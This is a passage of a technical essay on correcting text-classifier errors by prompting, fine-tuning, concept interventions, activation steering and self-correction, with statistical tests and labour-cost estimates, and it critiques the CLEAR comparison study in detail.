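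In one example from CEBaB, a customer complains about salty truffle pasta and an overcooked steak. The most influential training text was a complaint about an oversalted risotto and dry chicken. If the classifier had given the first review the wrong rating, a person could check whether the second was mislabeled. The same calculation can rank concepts by how much they help or harm the predictions. On CEBaB, disrupting the most harmful concept reduced its estimated negative influence from 5.67 to 3.21. The paper doesn't name the concept or report how the change affected accuracy, so it is unclear whether this would correct many errors.

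A classifier learns a shortcut such as gender from thousands of training texts, but tracing one misprediction may find only texts with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead looks for the training texts that affect a concept's activation, rather than the loss on one text. This could find the texts that taught the biography classifier to associate women with nursing, although nearly all the texts in that dataset would have contributed.

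In the main experiment in *CLIF*, Sun and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen training reviews an obviously wrong label, and the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT fell from 71.3% to 68.8%. When they set the weight of those reviews to zero, accuracy returned to 71.3%. Accuracy followed the same pattern with four other backbones. They conclude that influence functions can accurately identify misleading texts, but they already knew which 100 labels were wrong because they had changed them. A better test would be to hide that information and count how many of the 100 appear among the texts with the most harmful influence.

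## Measuring a correction, with an experiment that compares the methods

A correction can raise a classifier's score without fixing the errors it targeted, or it can fix those errors and cause new ones. To check, a developer has to run the old and new classifiers on the same texts and compare their predictions for each text.

### What to count

Suppose that a team has confirmed 40 reviews in which praise for the music led the classifier to give too many stars. The team uses 20 of them for the correction and sets the other 20 aside. It also collects 300 reviews that mention music and that the classifier got right, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled reviews. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

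| Texts | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flagged cases used for the correction | 0 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 20 similar flagged cases set aside | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 300 reviews on music that were right | 300 | 282 | 0 | 18 |
| 1,000 random reviews | 800 | 810 | 30 | 20 |

The 19 fixed cases in the first row show only that the correction worked on the reviews used to make it, since a classifier can memorise 20 reviews. The 14 fixed cases in the second row are evidence that it also works on new reviews of the same kind, although with so few texts the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Of the 300 music reviews that the classifier used to get right, it now gets 6% wrong, compared with 2.5% (20 of 800) in the random sample. The correction therefore does more damage close to the errors it was meant to fix. Even if none of the 300 had become wrong,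 the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 1%.

Researchers usually call newly broken cases negative flips and fixed ones positive flips, but they calculate the negative flip rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of texts, which gives 2.0% for the random sample above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of texts the old model got right, which gives 2.5%.

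A correction can only fix or break the predictions it changes, so the team needs labels only for the texts on which the original and corrected classifiers differ. If the prediction changes for 5% of 10,000 unlabelled reviews, someone has to label 500 reviews. At 30 seconds each, this takes 4.2 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. Ideally, the labeller doesn't know which classifier predicted which label.

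For a single-text correction, the useful figure is how many of the texts that people tried to correct came out right.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the correction

Some predictions change whenever a developer retrains a classifier. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT again on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. The table shows the results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

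| Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Newly broken | Fixed | Share of old errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 82.8 | 83.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 25 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 86.0 | 86.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 90.8 | 90.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 23 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 83.8 | 83.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 20 |

A new seed alone thus fixed between a fifth and a third of the old classifier's errors, while accuracy hardly changed. If a developer retrains a classifier with some flagged cases and it then gets a quarter of the held-out flagged cases right, the flagged cases used in training may have contributed nothing. A fair control is to retrain with a new seed but without the flagged cases and count how many errors that fixes. Xie and colleagues trained from the pretrained backbone; a few small training steps from the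 existing classifier should change fewer predictions. For a prompted model, the equivalent control is to run the old prompt twice, since many hosted models don't always return the same answer.

Switching to a better model can also introduce new errors. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT-base with the larger BERT-large on the duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but the new classifier got 2.8% of the texts wrong that the old one had got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the same problem when a developer fine-tunes the pretrained model again on old and new data together, and proposes blending the parameters of the old and new classifiers.

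Xie and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first, distillation, adds a term to the loss that penalises the new classifier for departing from the old one's probabilities, but only on texts that the old classifier got right and the new one currently gets wrong. Over seven tasks, this reduced the newly broken cases after a change of seed from an average of 4.3% to 3.0%. The second, a majority vote of five classifiers, reduced them to 1.9% but took about five times as much computation to run. When the new classifier was BERT-large, distillation left fewer newly broken cases than voting (2.9% against 3.6%).

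Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict which answers an update will break, using six updates of open language models, such as the step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The old model's low confidence explained only some of the newly broken answers. On multiple-choice questions, the closest of their tasks to classification, the new model's confidence was the most useful signal. On harder mathematics and on programming, the difference between the two models' probabilities was more often useful. No signal was best for every update. They suggest sending the riskiest texts back to the old model, which requires keeping both versions running.

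### McNemar's test

In the random sample of 1,000 reviews above, the correction fixed 30 and broke 20, so accuracy rose by one point, from 80% to 81%. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It ignores the 950 reviews that were right both times or wrong both times. If the correction made no real difference, each of the other 50 was as likely to be fixed as broken, like the toss of a coin. With b fixed and c newly broken cases, the test computes

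χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

which is 10² / 50 = 2 here. A standard table converts this into a p-value of 0.16. In other words, a correction without any real effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in six. By the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05, the gain is not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the correction failed. One point is still the best estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4.

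The same gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many predictions changed:

| Fixed | Newly broken | Gain in 1,000 texts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 point | 0.007 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 point | 0.16 |
| 110 | 100 | 1 point | 0.49 |

A paper that reports only the scores before and after a correction leaves out the numbers that readers would need for this test.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few predictions change. The exact test instead computes the coin-toss probability directly, but its p-values are too large. For a split of 30 and 20, it gives 0.20. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.16, the same as the formula. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses McNemar's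 test to compare two classifiers and switches to mid-p when fewer than 20 predictions change.

Detecting a small gain requires many texts. If a correction really fixes 3% of all texts and breaks 2%, a test on 1,685 texts, the size of the CEBaB test set, has about a 45% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 3,900 texts. On 50 texts, the size of the IMDB-C test set, fixing four and breaking none is a gain of eight points, but with a p-value of 0.06 it is not significant.

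The test compares only accuracy. To compare macro F1, a program can randomly swap or keep the two classifiers' predictions on each text, recalculate the difference in scores, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one. The test also assumes that the developer didn't choose the correction by its score on the same texts. Someone who tries 20 useless prompts has about a 40% chance of finding one that seems significantly better. The test makes no sense when people change only predictions they know to be wrong, because then no correct prediction can become wrong.

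### The CLEAR comparison

Tan and colleagues compared all three ways of correcting a classifier on the same datasets. They also tested activation steering, which shifts a model's internal representations, and their own system, CLEAR. The table shows macro F1 before and after correction, averaged over three runs. For the concept-based classifiers, it shows only the versions built on T5.

| Method | Model | CEBaB, test | CEBaB, development | IMDB-C, test | IMDB-C, development |
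|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4 | 45.87 → 48.32 | 46.52 → 46.52 | 68.74 → 69.84 | 69.35 → 69.35 |
| Fine-tuning | BERT | 79.75 → 81.23 | 80.03 → 76.43 | 72.11 → 74.26 | 74.52 → 71.69 |
| Fine-tuning | OPT | 81.37 → 82.16 | 82.65 → 80.84 | 79.98 → 81.05 | 80.62 → 75.42 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 82.65 → 83.34 | 82.64 → 80.67 | 79.87 → 81.53 | 81.85 → 77.62 |
| Activation steering | T5 | 82.65 → 83.29 | 82.64 → 82.64 | 79.87 → 81.25 | 81.85 → 81.85 |
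| Concept bottleneck | T5 | 80.63 → 81.05 | 81.05 → 81.05 | 78.26 → 79.95 | 79.58 → 79.58 |
| Concept bottleneck, machine-made labels | T5 | 77.22 → 76.87 | 78.25 → 78.25 | 76.30 → 75.68 | 76.83 → 76.83 |
| Concept embeddings | T5 | 80.69 → 81.42 | 81.32 → 81.32 | 79.64 → 80.72 | 79.83 → 79.83 |
| CLEAR | T5 | 81.30 → 82.14 | 81.62 → 81.62 | 80.63 → 80.95 | 80.25 → 80.25 |

Most corrections raised the test score by half a point to two points. In the ordinary concept bottleneck on CEBaB, the concept score rose 2.25 points, from 87.96 to 90.21, but the label score rose only 0.42 points, which would be expected if many wrong labels don't come from a wrong concept.

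Correcting concepts with GPT-4's labels lowered the scores of five of the six classifiers (three backbones on each of two review datasets). The concept scores of the two T5 versions also fell slightly, so some corrections must have replaced right values with wrong ones.

For the student essays in ASAP-C, lower scores are better:

| Method | Model | Test | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4 | 1.534 → 1.685 | 1.637 → 1.637 |
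| Fine-tuning | BERT | 0.753 → 0.626 | 0.804 → 0.939 |
| Fine-tuning | OPT | 0.728 → 0.604 | 0.769 → 0.862 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 0.714 → 0.581 | 0.752 → 0.842 |
| Activation steering | T5 | 0.714 → 0.634 | 0.752 → 0.752 |
| Concept bottleneck | T5 | 0.857 → 0.826 | 0.834 → 0.834 |
| Concept bottleneck, machine-made labels | T5 | 0.891 → 0.936 | 0.864 → 0.864 |
| Concept embeddings | T5 | 0.713 → 0.684 | 0.704 → 0.704 |
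| CLEAR | T5 | 0.694 → 0.624 | 0.684 → 0.684 |

Prompting made GPT-4's grades worse, which can easily happen if the person says only that a grade is wrong. For example, if the true grade is 6 and the model predicted 7, it may change its answer to 8, which doubles the error and quadruples the squared error. Tan and colleagues label the table's scores as mean squared error in one place and as its square root in another, so it is unclear which the table reports.

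### How far the results can be trusted

Tan and colleagues write that CLEAR "consistently outperforms baseline models", which holds for the other concept-based classifiers but not for fine-tuned T5, fine-tuned OPT or steered T5. All three end with higher scores than CLEAR on both review datasets, and the two fine-tuned models also end with a lower error on the essays. On CEBaB, T5 scored higher before any correction (82.65) than CLEAR did after correction (82.14). Another table in the same paper gives CLEAR's corrected score as 81.80, which would cut its gain from 0.84 points to 0.50.

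GPT-4 scored much lower than the other models, but unlike them, it had not been trained on these datasets, so the results don't show that prompting in general is the worse method of correction. GPT-4 may have scored low on five-star ratings simply because it wasn't trained on how generously these raters gave stars. Its score of 68.74 on film reviews is harder to explain, because Valdes Gonzalez measured 96.1 for the later GPT-4o on a similar task. The prompt may have been faulty, or a program may have misread the answers. Tan and colleagues' April 2025 version of the paper adds that they used zero-shot and few-shot prompting, but it gives one score for both and doesn't include the prompts.

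#### Flagged cases in the test score

Neither that version nor the preprint of March 2024 states how many cases were flagged or whether the researchers scored the same cases again after the correction. For fine-tuning, the scores suggest they did. The development and test texts come from the same source, so a real improvement should show up in both. Yet in all nine combinations of backbone and dataset, the test result improved and the development result got worse. The simplest explanation is that the researchers trained the models on test texts the models had mispredicted, then included those texts in the test score.

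If so, the development score is the better guide to new texts, and fine-tuning made the classifiers worse. T5 lost about two points on the CEBaB development set. A similar loss on the unflagged test reviews would mean about 33 fewer correct reviews, so T5 would have had to fix around 45 flagged cases to end up with a net gain of about 12. (These counts treat a point of macro F1 as a point of accuracy, which is only roughly right.) Part of the drop could be due to the researchers having kept the version of each model that did best on the development set, which slightly inflates the score before correction. This effect was probably small for T5 on CEBaB, because its development and test scores were almost identical at the start.

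The other methods' unchanged development scores don't show that those methods are safer than fine-tuning. When a person corrects individual test reviews, by prompt or by concept, the development reviews aren't affected, so their score has to stay the same. Tan and colleagues label the drops after fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting and count the absence of such drops as an advantage of CLEAR. A fair test would apply each general correction to texts that nobody had flagged. CLEAR and activation steering can both change the prediction for any text, so it is odd that the development scores for T5 are identical to the last digit before and after correction. Perhaps the researchers didn't apply those corrections to the development set.

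#### How many errors people corrected

We can't calculate how often a correction worked without the number of flagged cases. On the film reviews, GPT-4 got about 15 of the 50 test reviews wrong. With only two classes, an objection to one answer implies that the other is right, so if people had objected to all 15 errors and GPT-4 had switched its answer each time, the score would have been 100. Instead it rose by 1.1 points, about half a review per run. Either people flagged hardly any errors or GPT-4 nearly always repeated its answer, and the paper doesn't report which.

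The concept corrections also covered only some of the errors. Correcting every wrong concept would have raised the concept score to 100. In the T5 bottleneck, the corrections closed about a fifth of the gap to 100 on CEBaB and 7% of it on IMDB-C. More corrections could have produced a larger gain, so the table doesn't show whether correcting concepts is more effective than fine-tuning.

It is unclear which texts people corrected. Tan and colleagues write that human experts identify the mispredictions for concept bottleneck models. IMDB-C has only two classes, so changing a wrong label always makes it right, and corrections limited to mispredictions can't lower the score. But all three classifiers with machine-made concept labels scored lower on IMDB-C after correction, so a person or a program must have changed concepts in reviews the classifiers had already labelled correctly.

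#### Chance

The differences between methods on IMDB-C mean little because each test review accounts for two points of accuracy. The largest gain, 2.15 points for BERT, is about one more review classified correctly per run, and CLEAR's gain of 0.32 points is less than one review across all three runs combined.

CEBaB is large enough to be more informative, but the gains are still small. T5's gain of 0.69 points after fine-tuning is about 12 of 1,685 reviews. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a new seed broke 1.95% of the predictions on the least affected of the seven tasks. If fine-tuning broke the same share on CEBaB, it broke 33 predictions and fixed 45, which gives a p-value of 0.17. Averaging three runs makes the result somewhat more reliable, but the paper doesn't show how much the runs differed.

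The fine-tuned BERT's macro F1 of 79.75 on CEBaB is also puzzling. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, a fine-tuned BERT gave 68.8% of the CEBaB reviews the right rating. Macro F1 can be higher than accuracy if the rare classes are the easy ones, but 11 points is a large gap. It may come from differences in the data or from the formula.

### Activation steering

The steering method in the comparison is ITI, short for inference-time intervention. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it to make language models give more truthful answers. They had found that a model often represents internally whether an answer is true, even when it goes on to give a false one. Their method works as follows:

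1. Collect questions with answers that people have labelled as true or false, run the model on them, and record the output of every attention head. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from other words in the text.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. The best one was right 83.3% of the time.
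3. Select the heads with the best probes. For LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, they used 48.
4. For each selected head, find the direction that leads from its average output for false answers to its average output for true ones.
5. Whenever the model generates a word, shift the output of these heads in that direction.

The shift is

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.02 and α is 15, the value they chose, the output moves by 0.30. If the shift is too strong, the model increasingly answers "I have no comment", which is never false but doesn't help anyone. The direction also matters. In a separate comparison, shifting the outputs in random directions raised the main score only from 30.5 to 31.2, while the true direction raised it to 42.3.

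Li and colleagues also compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They used the same model and the same share of the questions (5%) for each method. They reported two scores. The first multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and the second is accuracy when the model chooses between given answers.

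| Method | Truthful and informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples and steering | 51.4 | 32.5 |

In this comparison, prompting did best and fine-tuning worst, which reverses the order of the final scores in the CLEAR study. This is probably because all the methods here started from the same untrained model and had only about 40 questions to learn from. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because the researchers alternated it with training on general web text to stop the model from drifting. Steering made almost no difference to performance on the multiple-choice task, which is the closest to classification.

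Steering did nearly as well as fine-tuning in the CLEAR study, which is surprising because a fixed shift that changes some incorrect ratings from five to four would also change some correct ones. Tan and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the method to restaurant reviews, which aren't true or false in the way that answers to questions are.

They also describe steering as needing no human labels and slowing the model down. Neither description fits the original method. Its probes need labelled answers, though a few dozen questions are enough. The shift is the same for every text, so a developer can add it permanently to the model's parameters, and Li and colleagues put the extra computation at close to zero.

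### What a better comparison would need

Few experiments compare several methods on the same errors. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Murty and colleagues compared fine-tuning with written patches, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared fine-tuning with removing a concept, but in both studies the two methods received different information.

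A more conclusive experiment would start from one open model that can follow instructions, and add a concept layer to a copy of it. People would flag one set of errors and record the right label and any wrong concepts for each. Each method would use the same cases. For prompting, the developer could use the format in *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025), where each example in the prompt shows a text, the label the model predicted and the correct label. In one of the paper's prompts, the model had mislabeled four of the eight examples, and the other four show it what not to change. Fine-tuning could use the same eight texts. For concept intervention, a person could correct the concepts for the four texts the model mislabeled.

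The researchers would also have to choose a form of concept correction that can affect later texts, such as changing a concept's weight, because resetting a concept's value corrects only one review. They could then report how many errors each method fixed and how many it introduced in texts not used in the correction, along with the same counts for a model retrained without the flagged cases.

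## Human labour, and what can be automated

The three ways of correcting a classifier differ in when people do the work. Some take days of labelling before anyone can correct the first error, while others take almost no preparation but require the same effort again for every mistake.

| Method | People, at the start | People, per error | People, per later text | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection in the prompt | Write a prompt | Find the error and object | Keep reviewing | One more answer per objection |
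| Rule or example in the prompt | Label some texts for testing | Find and label the error, perhaps write a rule | None | A longer prompt for every text |
| Fine-tuning on flagged cases | Label a training set and a test sample | Find and label the error | None | One training run per batch of errors |
| Resetting a concept value | Label the training texts and their concepts | Find the error and check the concepts | Keep reviewing | Almost none |
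| Changing a concept's weight | The same, or choose concepts for a model to score | One decision per concept | None | Almost none, or a training run |
| CLEAR | Label the training texts and their concepts | None | None | Extra modules for doubtful texts |

"None" in the fourth column applies only if the team accepts whatever errors remain. Finding an error usually takes longer than correcting it. At 30 seconds per text and an error rate of 5%, a reviewer reads for ten minutes to find one error, which may then take a minute to correct. Training a small classifier takes few resources by comparison. Tan and colleagues used a single graphics processor and at most 30 passes through the data.

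### The price of concept labels

Labelling four concepts in each of CEBaB's 1,755 training texts requires 7,020 labels, or 19.5 hours of work, assuming ten seconds per label. Labelling the development and test texts, to measure how accurate the concepts are, adds 37 hours. If five people label every text, as in CEBaB, the training texts alone take 97.5 hours.

In 19.5 hours, a reviewer could instead read 2,340 reviews at 30 seconds each. RoBERTa with a concept bottleneck gave 29% of the CEBaB reviews the wrong rating, so the reviewer would find about 680 errors to use for fine-tuning or for testing prompts. Concept labels are therefore hard to justify unless the team also needs the concepts to explain decisions.

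The annotation work also grows with the number of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that *m* concepts take *m* times the usual work. That is probably a little high for text, since a person can read a review once and answer several questions about it. But the most popular image dataset has 312 concepts for each of 11,788 bird photographs, and labelling them all at ten seconds per label would take over 10,000 hours.

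A language model can score the concepts instead. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for hate speech and the replies that oppose it, which uses adjectives such as "insulting" as concepts. A program asks the language model Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes the text. The concept's value is the probability that the answer begins with "yes", and a small network computes the label from these values. The classifier's macro F1 averaged 68.5 over five datasets, compared with 71.3 for the best fine-tuned model. However, each new text also requires a question for every adjective. Test scores levelled off only at around 100 adjectives, so classifying a million comments would take about 100 million questions.

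Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, avoid both the labels and the questions. They insert a layer into a trained language model. The layer describes each text by its similarity to 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system, then converts this description back into the model's usual representation. This loses some information, so the later layers need further training, which took between 5.5 and 7.5 hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed within half a percentage point of the original 90.8%.

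A user can turn a concept down for all texts. When Bidusa and Markovitch did this with "Economy", the classifier's predictions for some reviews with complaints about prices changed from negative to positive. They give only examples, so it is unclear how many other predictions changed.

### When a general correction pays for itself

A general correction takes more work than a single-text one but saves work on later texts. Suppose that it takes *G* minutes, including labelling and testing, while correcting one known error by hand takes *s* minutes. Let *e* be the share of texts with this kind of error, *r* the share of those errors that the general correction fixes, and *b* the share of all texts that it newly breaks. Over *n* later texts, correcting every error by hand takes *n* × *e* × *s* minutes. With the general correction, people spend *G* minutes and then correct what is left, which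 takes *n* × [(1 − *r*) × *e* + *b*] × *s* minutes. The two totals are equal when

n = G / [s × (r × e − b)]

A correction that takes eight hours of work might fix 70% of an error that affects 2% of texts, but introduce new errors in 0.4% of texts. If correcting one error by hand takes a minute, the correction saves as much time as it took after 480 / (1.4% − 0.4%) = 48,000 texts. If it introduces errors in 0.9% of texts, the number rises to 96,000, and at 1.4% or more it never makes up the time.

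The formula leaves out the time people spend looking for errors, which is the same in both cases if they keep reading every text. If they stop reading after the general correction, and each text takes 30 seconds to read, they save the eight hours they spent on the correction after 960 texts, but they no longer catch the remaining errors.

### CLEAR: correction without human flags

CLEAR is meant to make the search for errors automatic as well. Tan and colleagues changed the backbone so that each concept uses its own part of the network. They divided some of its layers into parallel modules, or made several copies of them. Such modules are known as experts, though no people are involved. For each concept, a small network called a router scores the experts, and only the *T* experts with the highest scores process the text. The layer's output is the sum

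output = Σ (router score × expert's output)

over all the concepts and their chosen experts. The system handles a new text as follows:

1. Estimate each concept with *T* experts.
2. Calculate the entropy of the router's scores and of the concept scores.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the results into a confident group and a doubtful one.
4. Mark a concept as a likely error if both its routing and its concept score are doubtful.
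5. Estimate the marked concepts again with more experts, and recompute the label.

For a list of probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p

If the three values of a concept have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. (Tan and colleagues write that a concept is suspect if its confidence is above the threshold, but presumably they mean entropy.) With k-means, nobody has to choose a threshold, but the method always produces two groups, even for a concept that the classifier almost never gets wrong.

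Using more experts doesn't change any parameters, but it helps only marginally unless the model was trained to do so. Tan and colleagues therefore raised the number of experts gradually during the second half of training. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of experts.

To test how well CLEAR selects its cases, they compared it with an oracle that knew which predictions were wrong, and with a version that used all the experts for every text. The table shows the change in macro F1 for the two review datasets and the reduction in error for the essays, so higher is better throughout:

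| Which cases get more experts | CEBaB | IMDB-C | ASAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | −2.49 | −2.08 | −0.032 |
| Those that CLEAR marks | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.070 |
| Those that the oracle marks | +0.76 | +0.73 | +0.097 |

CLEAR achieved 66% of the oracle's gain on CEBaB, 44% on IMDB-C and 72% on ASAP-C. The paper reports two corrected scores for CEBaB, 81.80 and 82.14. The 66% figure uses 81.80, which is more plausible because the oracle reached only 82.06.

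Using all the experts for every text made the classifier worse, which Tan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. False alarms may therefore harm the classifier's performance as well as waste computation.

Even when the oracle identified every error, the extra experts closed only 4% of the gap between the original CEBaB score and 100, and 23% of the gap on the concepts. This is the more serious problem for this approach, because it means better error detection would help CLEAR very little. Most errors remain after a second attempt by a larger part of the same network, which learned from the same texts. A person who had found those errors could have entered the right labels directly.

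#### Confident errors

Entropy is calculated from the predicted probabilities, without the correct label. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 for a restaurant's noise level, the entropy is 0.11 whether the review praises the quiet or never mentions noise. CLEAR would treat both predictions as confident and leave them unchanged, although the second is wrong.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut is especially likely to make errors with high confidence. The biography classifier, for example, probably misclassified female professors with high confidence. Clustering finds texts on which the classifier has low confidence, but may miss a systematic error that affects thousands of texts it classifies confidently. Such systematic errors most need a general correction, so it is unwise to reduce human review of them.

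### Asking the model to check itself

A large prompted model can review its own answer without any special architecture. Unlike a person's objection, this review gives the model no outside information about whether its first answer was wrong. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning questions this way. They also noted that some earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers, for example to decide when the model should stop revising.

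Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains, particularly on tasks that require multi-step reasoning or specialist knowledge. Methods that consult outside sources improved results more consistently than those that rely on the model alone.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that the benefit of self-correction depends on how easily the model can check an answer. They tested five models on several tasks, including a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. On the puzzle, self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model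 they tried on those questions, improved from 84.0% to 85.1%.

Models gained almost nothing or got worse on tasks that needed little reasoning and were hard to verify, such as recommending films. Rating a review is probably one of these tasks, since there is no rule for whether praise for the music is worth a fifth star. A detailed moderation policy would give the model more to check its answer against.

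#### Corrected and spoiled answers

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on three tasks. Having models review their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage and the task closest to text classification. Accuracy also fell for 10 of 28 models on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

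If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%. But it had answered 89% of the questions correctly at first, so the harm rate applied to far more answers. It corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

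Setting the change to zero shows when a second look stops helping:

A = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Reviewing its answers would make a model with Llama's rates more accurate if fewer than about 87% of its first answers were correct, and less accurate if more were. Self-correction could therefore reduce accuracy most in classifiers that are already good.

Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models, and all of them lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. A neutral request lowered it least, while more forceful requests to change the answer made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

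A developer can train a small program to predict from a model's first answer whether a revision will help. With Qwen2.5-7B, revising every answer reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. On the cause-and-effect questions, however, the program rejected a Qwen3 model's revisions, even though they would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the program's training and test questions were separate.

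Telling a model about its past errors can also make it perform worse. *Corrective In-Context Learning* reports a test with two labels, subjective and objective, in which one model scored 87.1 when none of the examples in the prompt contained a corrected error, 57.2 when half did, and 15.2 when all did. A score that far below chance suggests the model had learned to switch every label. A developer who puts corrected errors in a prompt should also include plenty of correct predictions and test different proportions.

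A model may sometimes fail to correct an error because it treats the answer as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that language models correct errors in text from someone else but miss the same errors in their own output. It proposes reviewing the answer in a new session, where the model has no record of having written it. A developer can easily try this by sending the text and the proposed label in a fresh prompt.

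#### Feedback on the model's bias

A model may do better with information about its general tendencies. In *LUCID* (2026), a language model judged whether individual steps in a chain of reasoning were sound. It then received statistics on its biases and rated the steps again. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, and the number of sound steps it wrongly rejected fell from 144 to 76.

The feedback made the model flag fewer steps as unsound without making it much better at finding errors. The published scores imply that about 84 of the 1,000 steps were unsound and that the corrected model found just 17 of them. Calling every step sound would have been about 92% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the recall of the two classes, was only 56.0% after the correction, and guessing would give 50%. People must also still label cases to measure the bias.

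### Machine labellers

Language models could save more labour by labelling concepts and errors in place of people. Nahum and colleagues' results for errors are fairly encouraging, provided that experts check what the models flag.

The evidence is worse for concept labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a test in which a language model's labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A classifier trained on those labels still reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8% lower than with expert labels. The small drop may be misleading, since leakage can keep the final labels accurate until someone tries to correct the concepts.

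In Skirzyński and colleagues' test on robot images, a bottleneck whose concepts had been chosen by a language model predicted the type of robot correctly for 72.7% of the images. Correcting all the uncertain concepts with their true values reduced accuracy to 64.1%. When a language model also made the corrections, accuracy fell to 41.1%, worse than tossing a coin. The corrections didn't help concept embedding models either, but their accuracy stayed at about 85%.

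A labeller's average accuracy doesn't show how useful its labels are. With the seven true concepts, the simulated expert achieved 42% of the possible gain, while a language model that was equally accurate on average achieved only 11%, because it could not judge whether the robots had knees. When the researchers swapped the two labellers' answers for that concept alone, the two gains were swapped as well.

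Labadie-Tamayo et al. asked fifteen colleagues who had not worked on the project to judge machine-scored concepts. Each person saw eight replies to hateful comments, with the predicted type of reply and the five adjectives that had contributed most to that prediction. They considered 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. For replies that cited facts, 62% were relevant, but for those that asked a question only 25% were, perhaps because adjectives are a poor way to recognise a question.

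A team can test a model's labelling before relying on it. Two people could each label the four concepts in 200 reviews in about 4.4 hours in total, at ten seconds per label. The team can then compare the model's labels with the human labels for each concept, and let the model label only the concepts on which it is accurate enough. The team should also check that correcting the concepts improves the final labels.

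### Passing doubtful cases to people

A classifier can also label the easy texts alone and leave the doubtful ones to people. For two classes, the developer chooses a threshold τ, and the classifier gives no label if its probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. Coverage is the share of texts it labels. Requiring higher accuracy usually lowers coverage, so people have to label more texts.

With a concept bottleneck, a person may not have to judge the whole case. They can check one or two doubtful concepts, and the classifier then computes the label again. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit as

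work saved = coverage − average share of concepts that a person checks

They tested this on images of completed Sudoku puzzles, half of them valid. A valid puzzle has to satisfy 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block, and each condition is a concept. The classifier had to be 99% accurate on the puzzles it labelled. The table shows the results in percent for the standard concept bottleneck:

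| | Clear images, coverage | Clear images, work saved | Blurred images, coverage | Blurred images, work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human checks | 79.8 | 79.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
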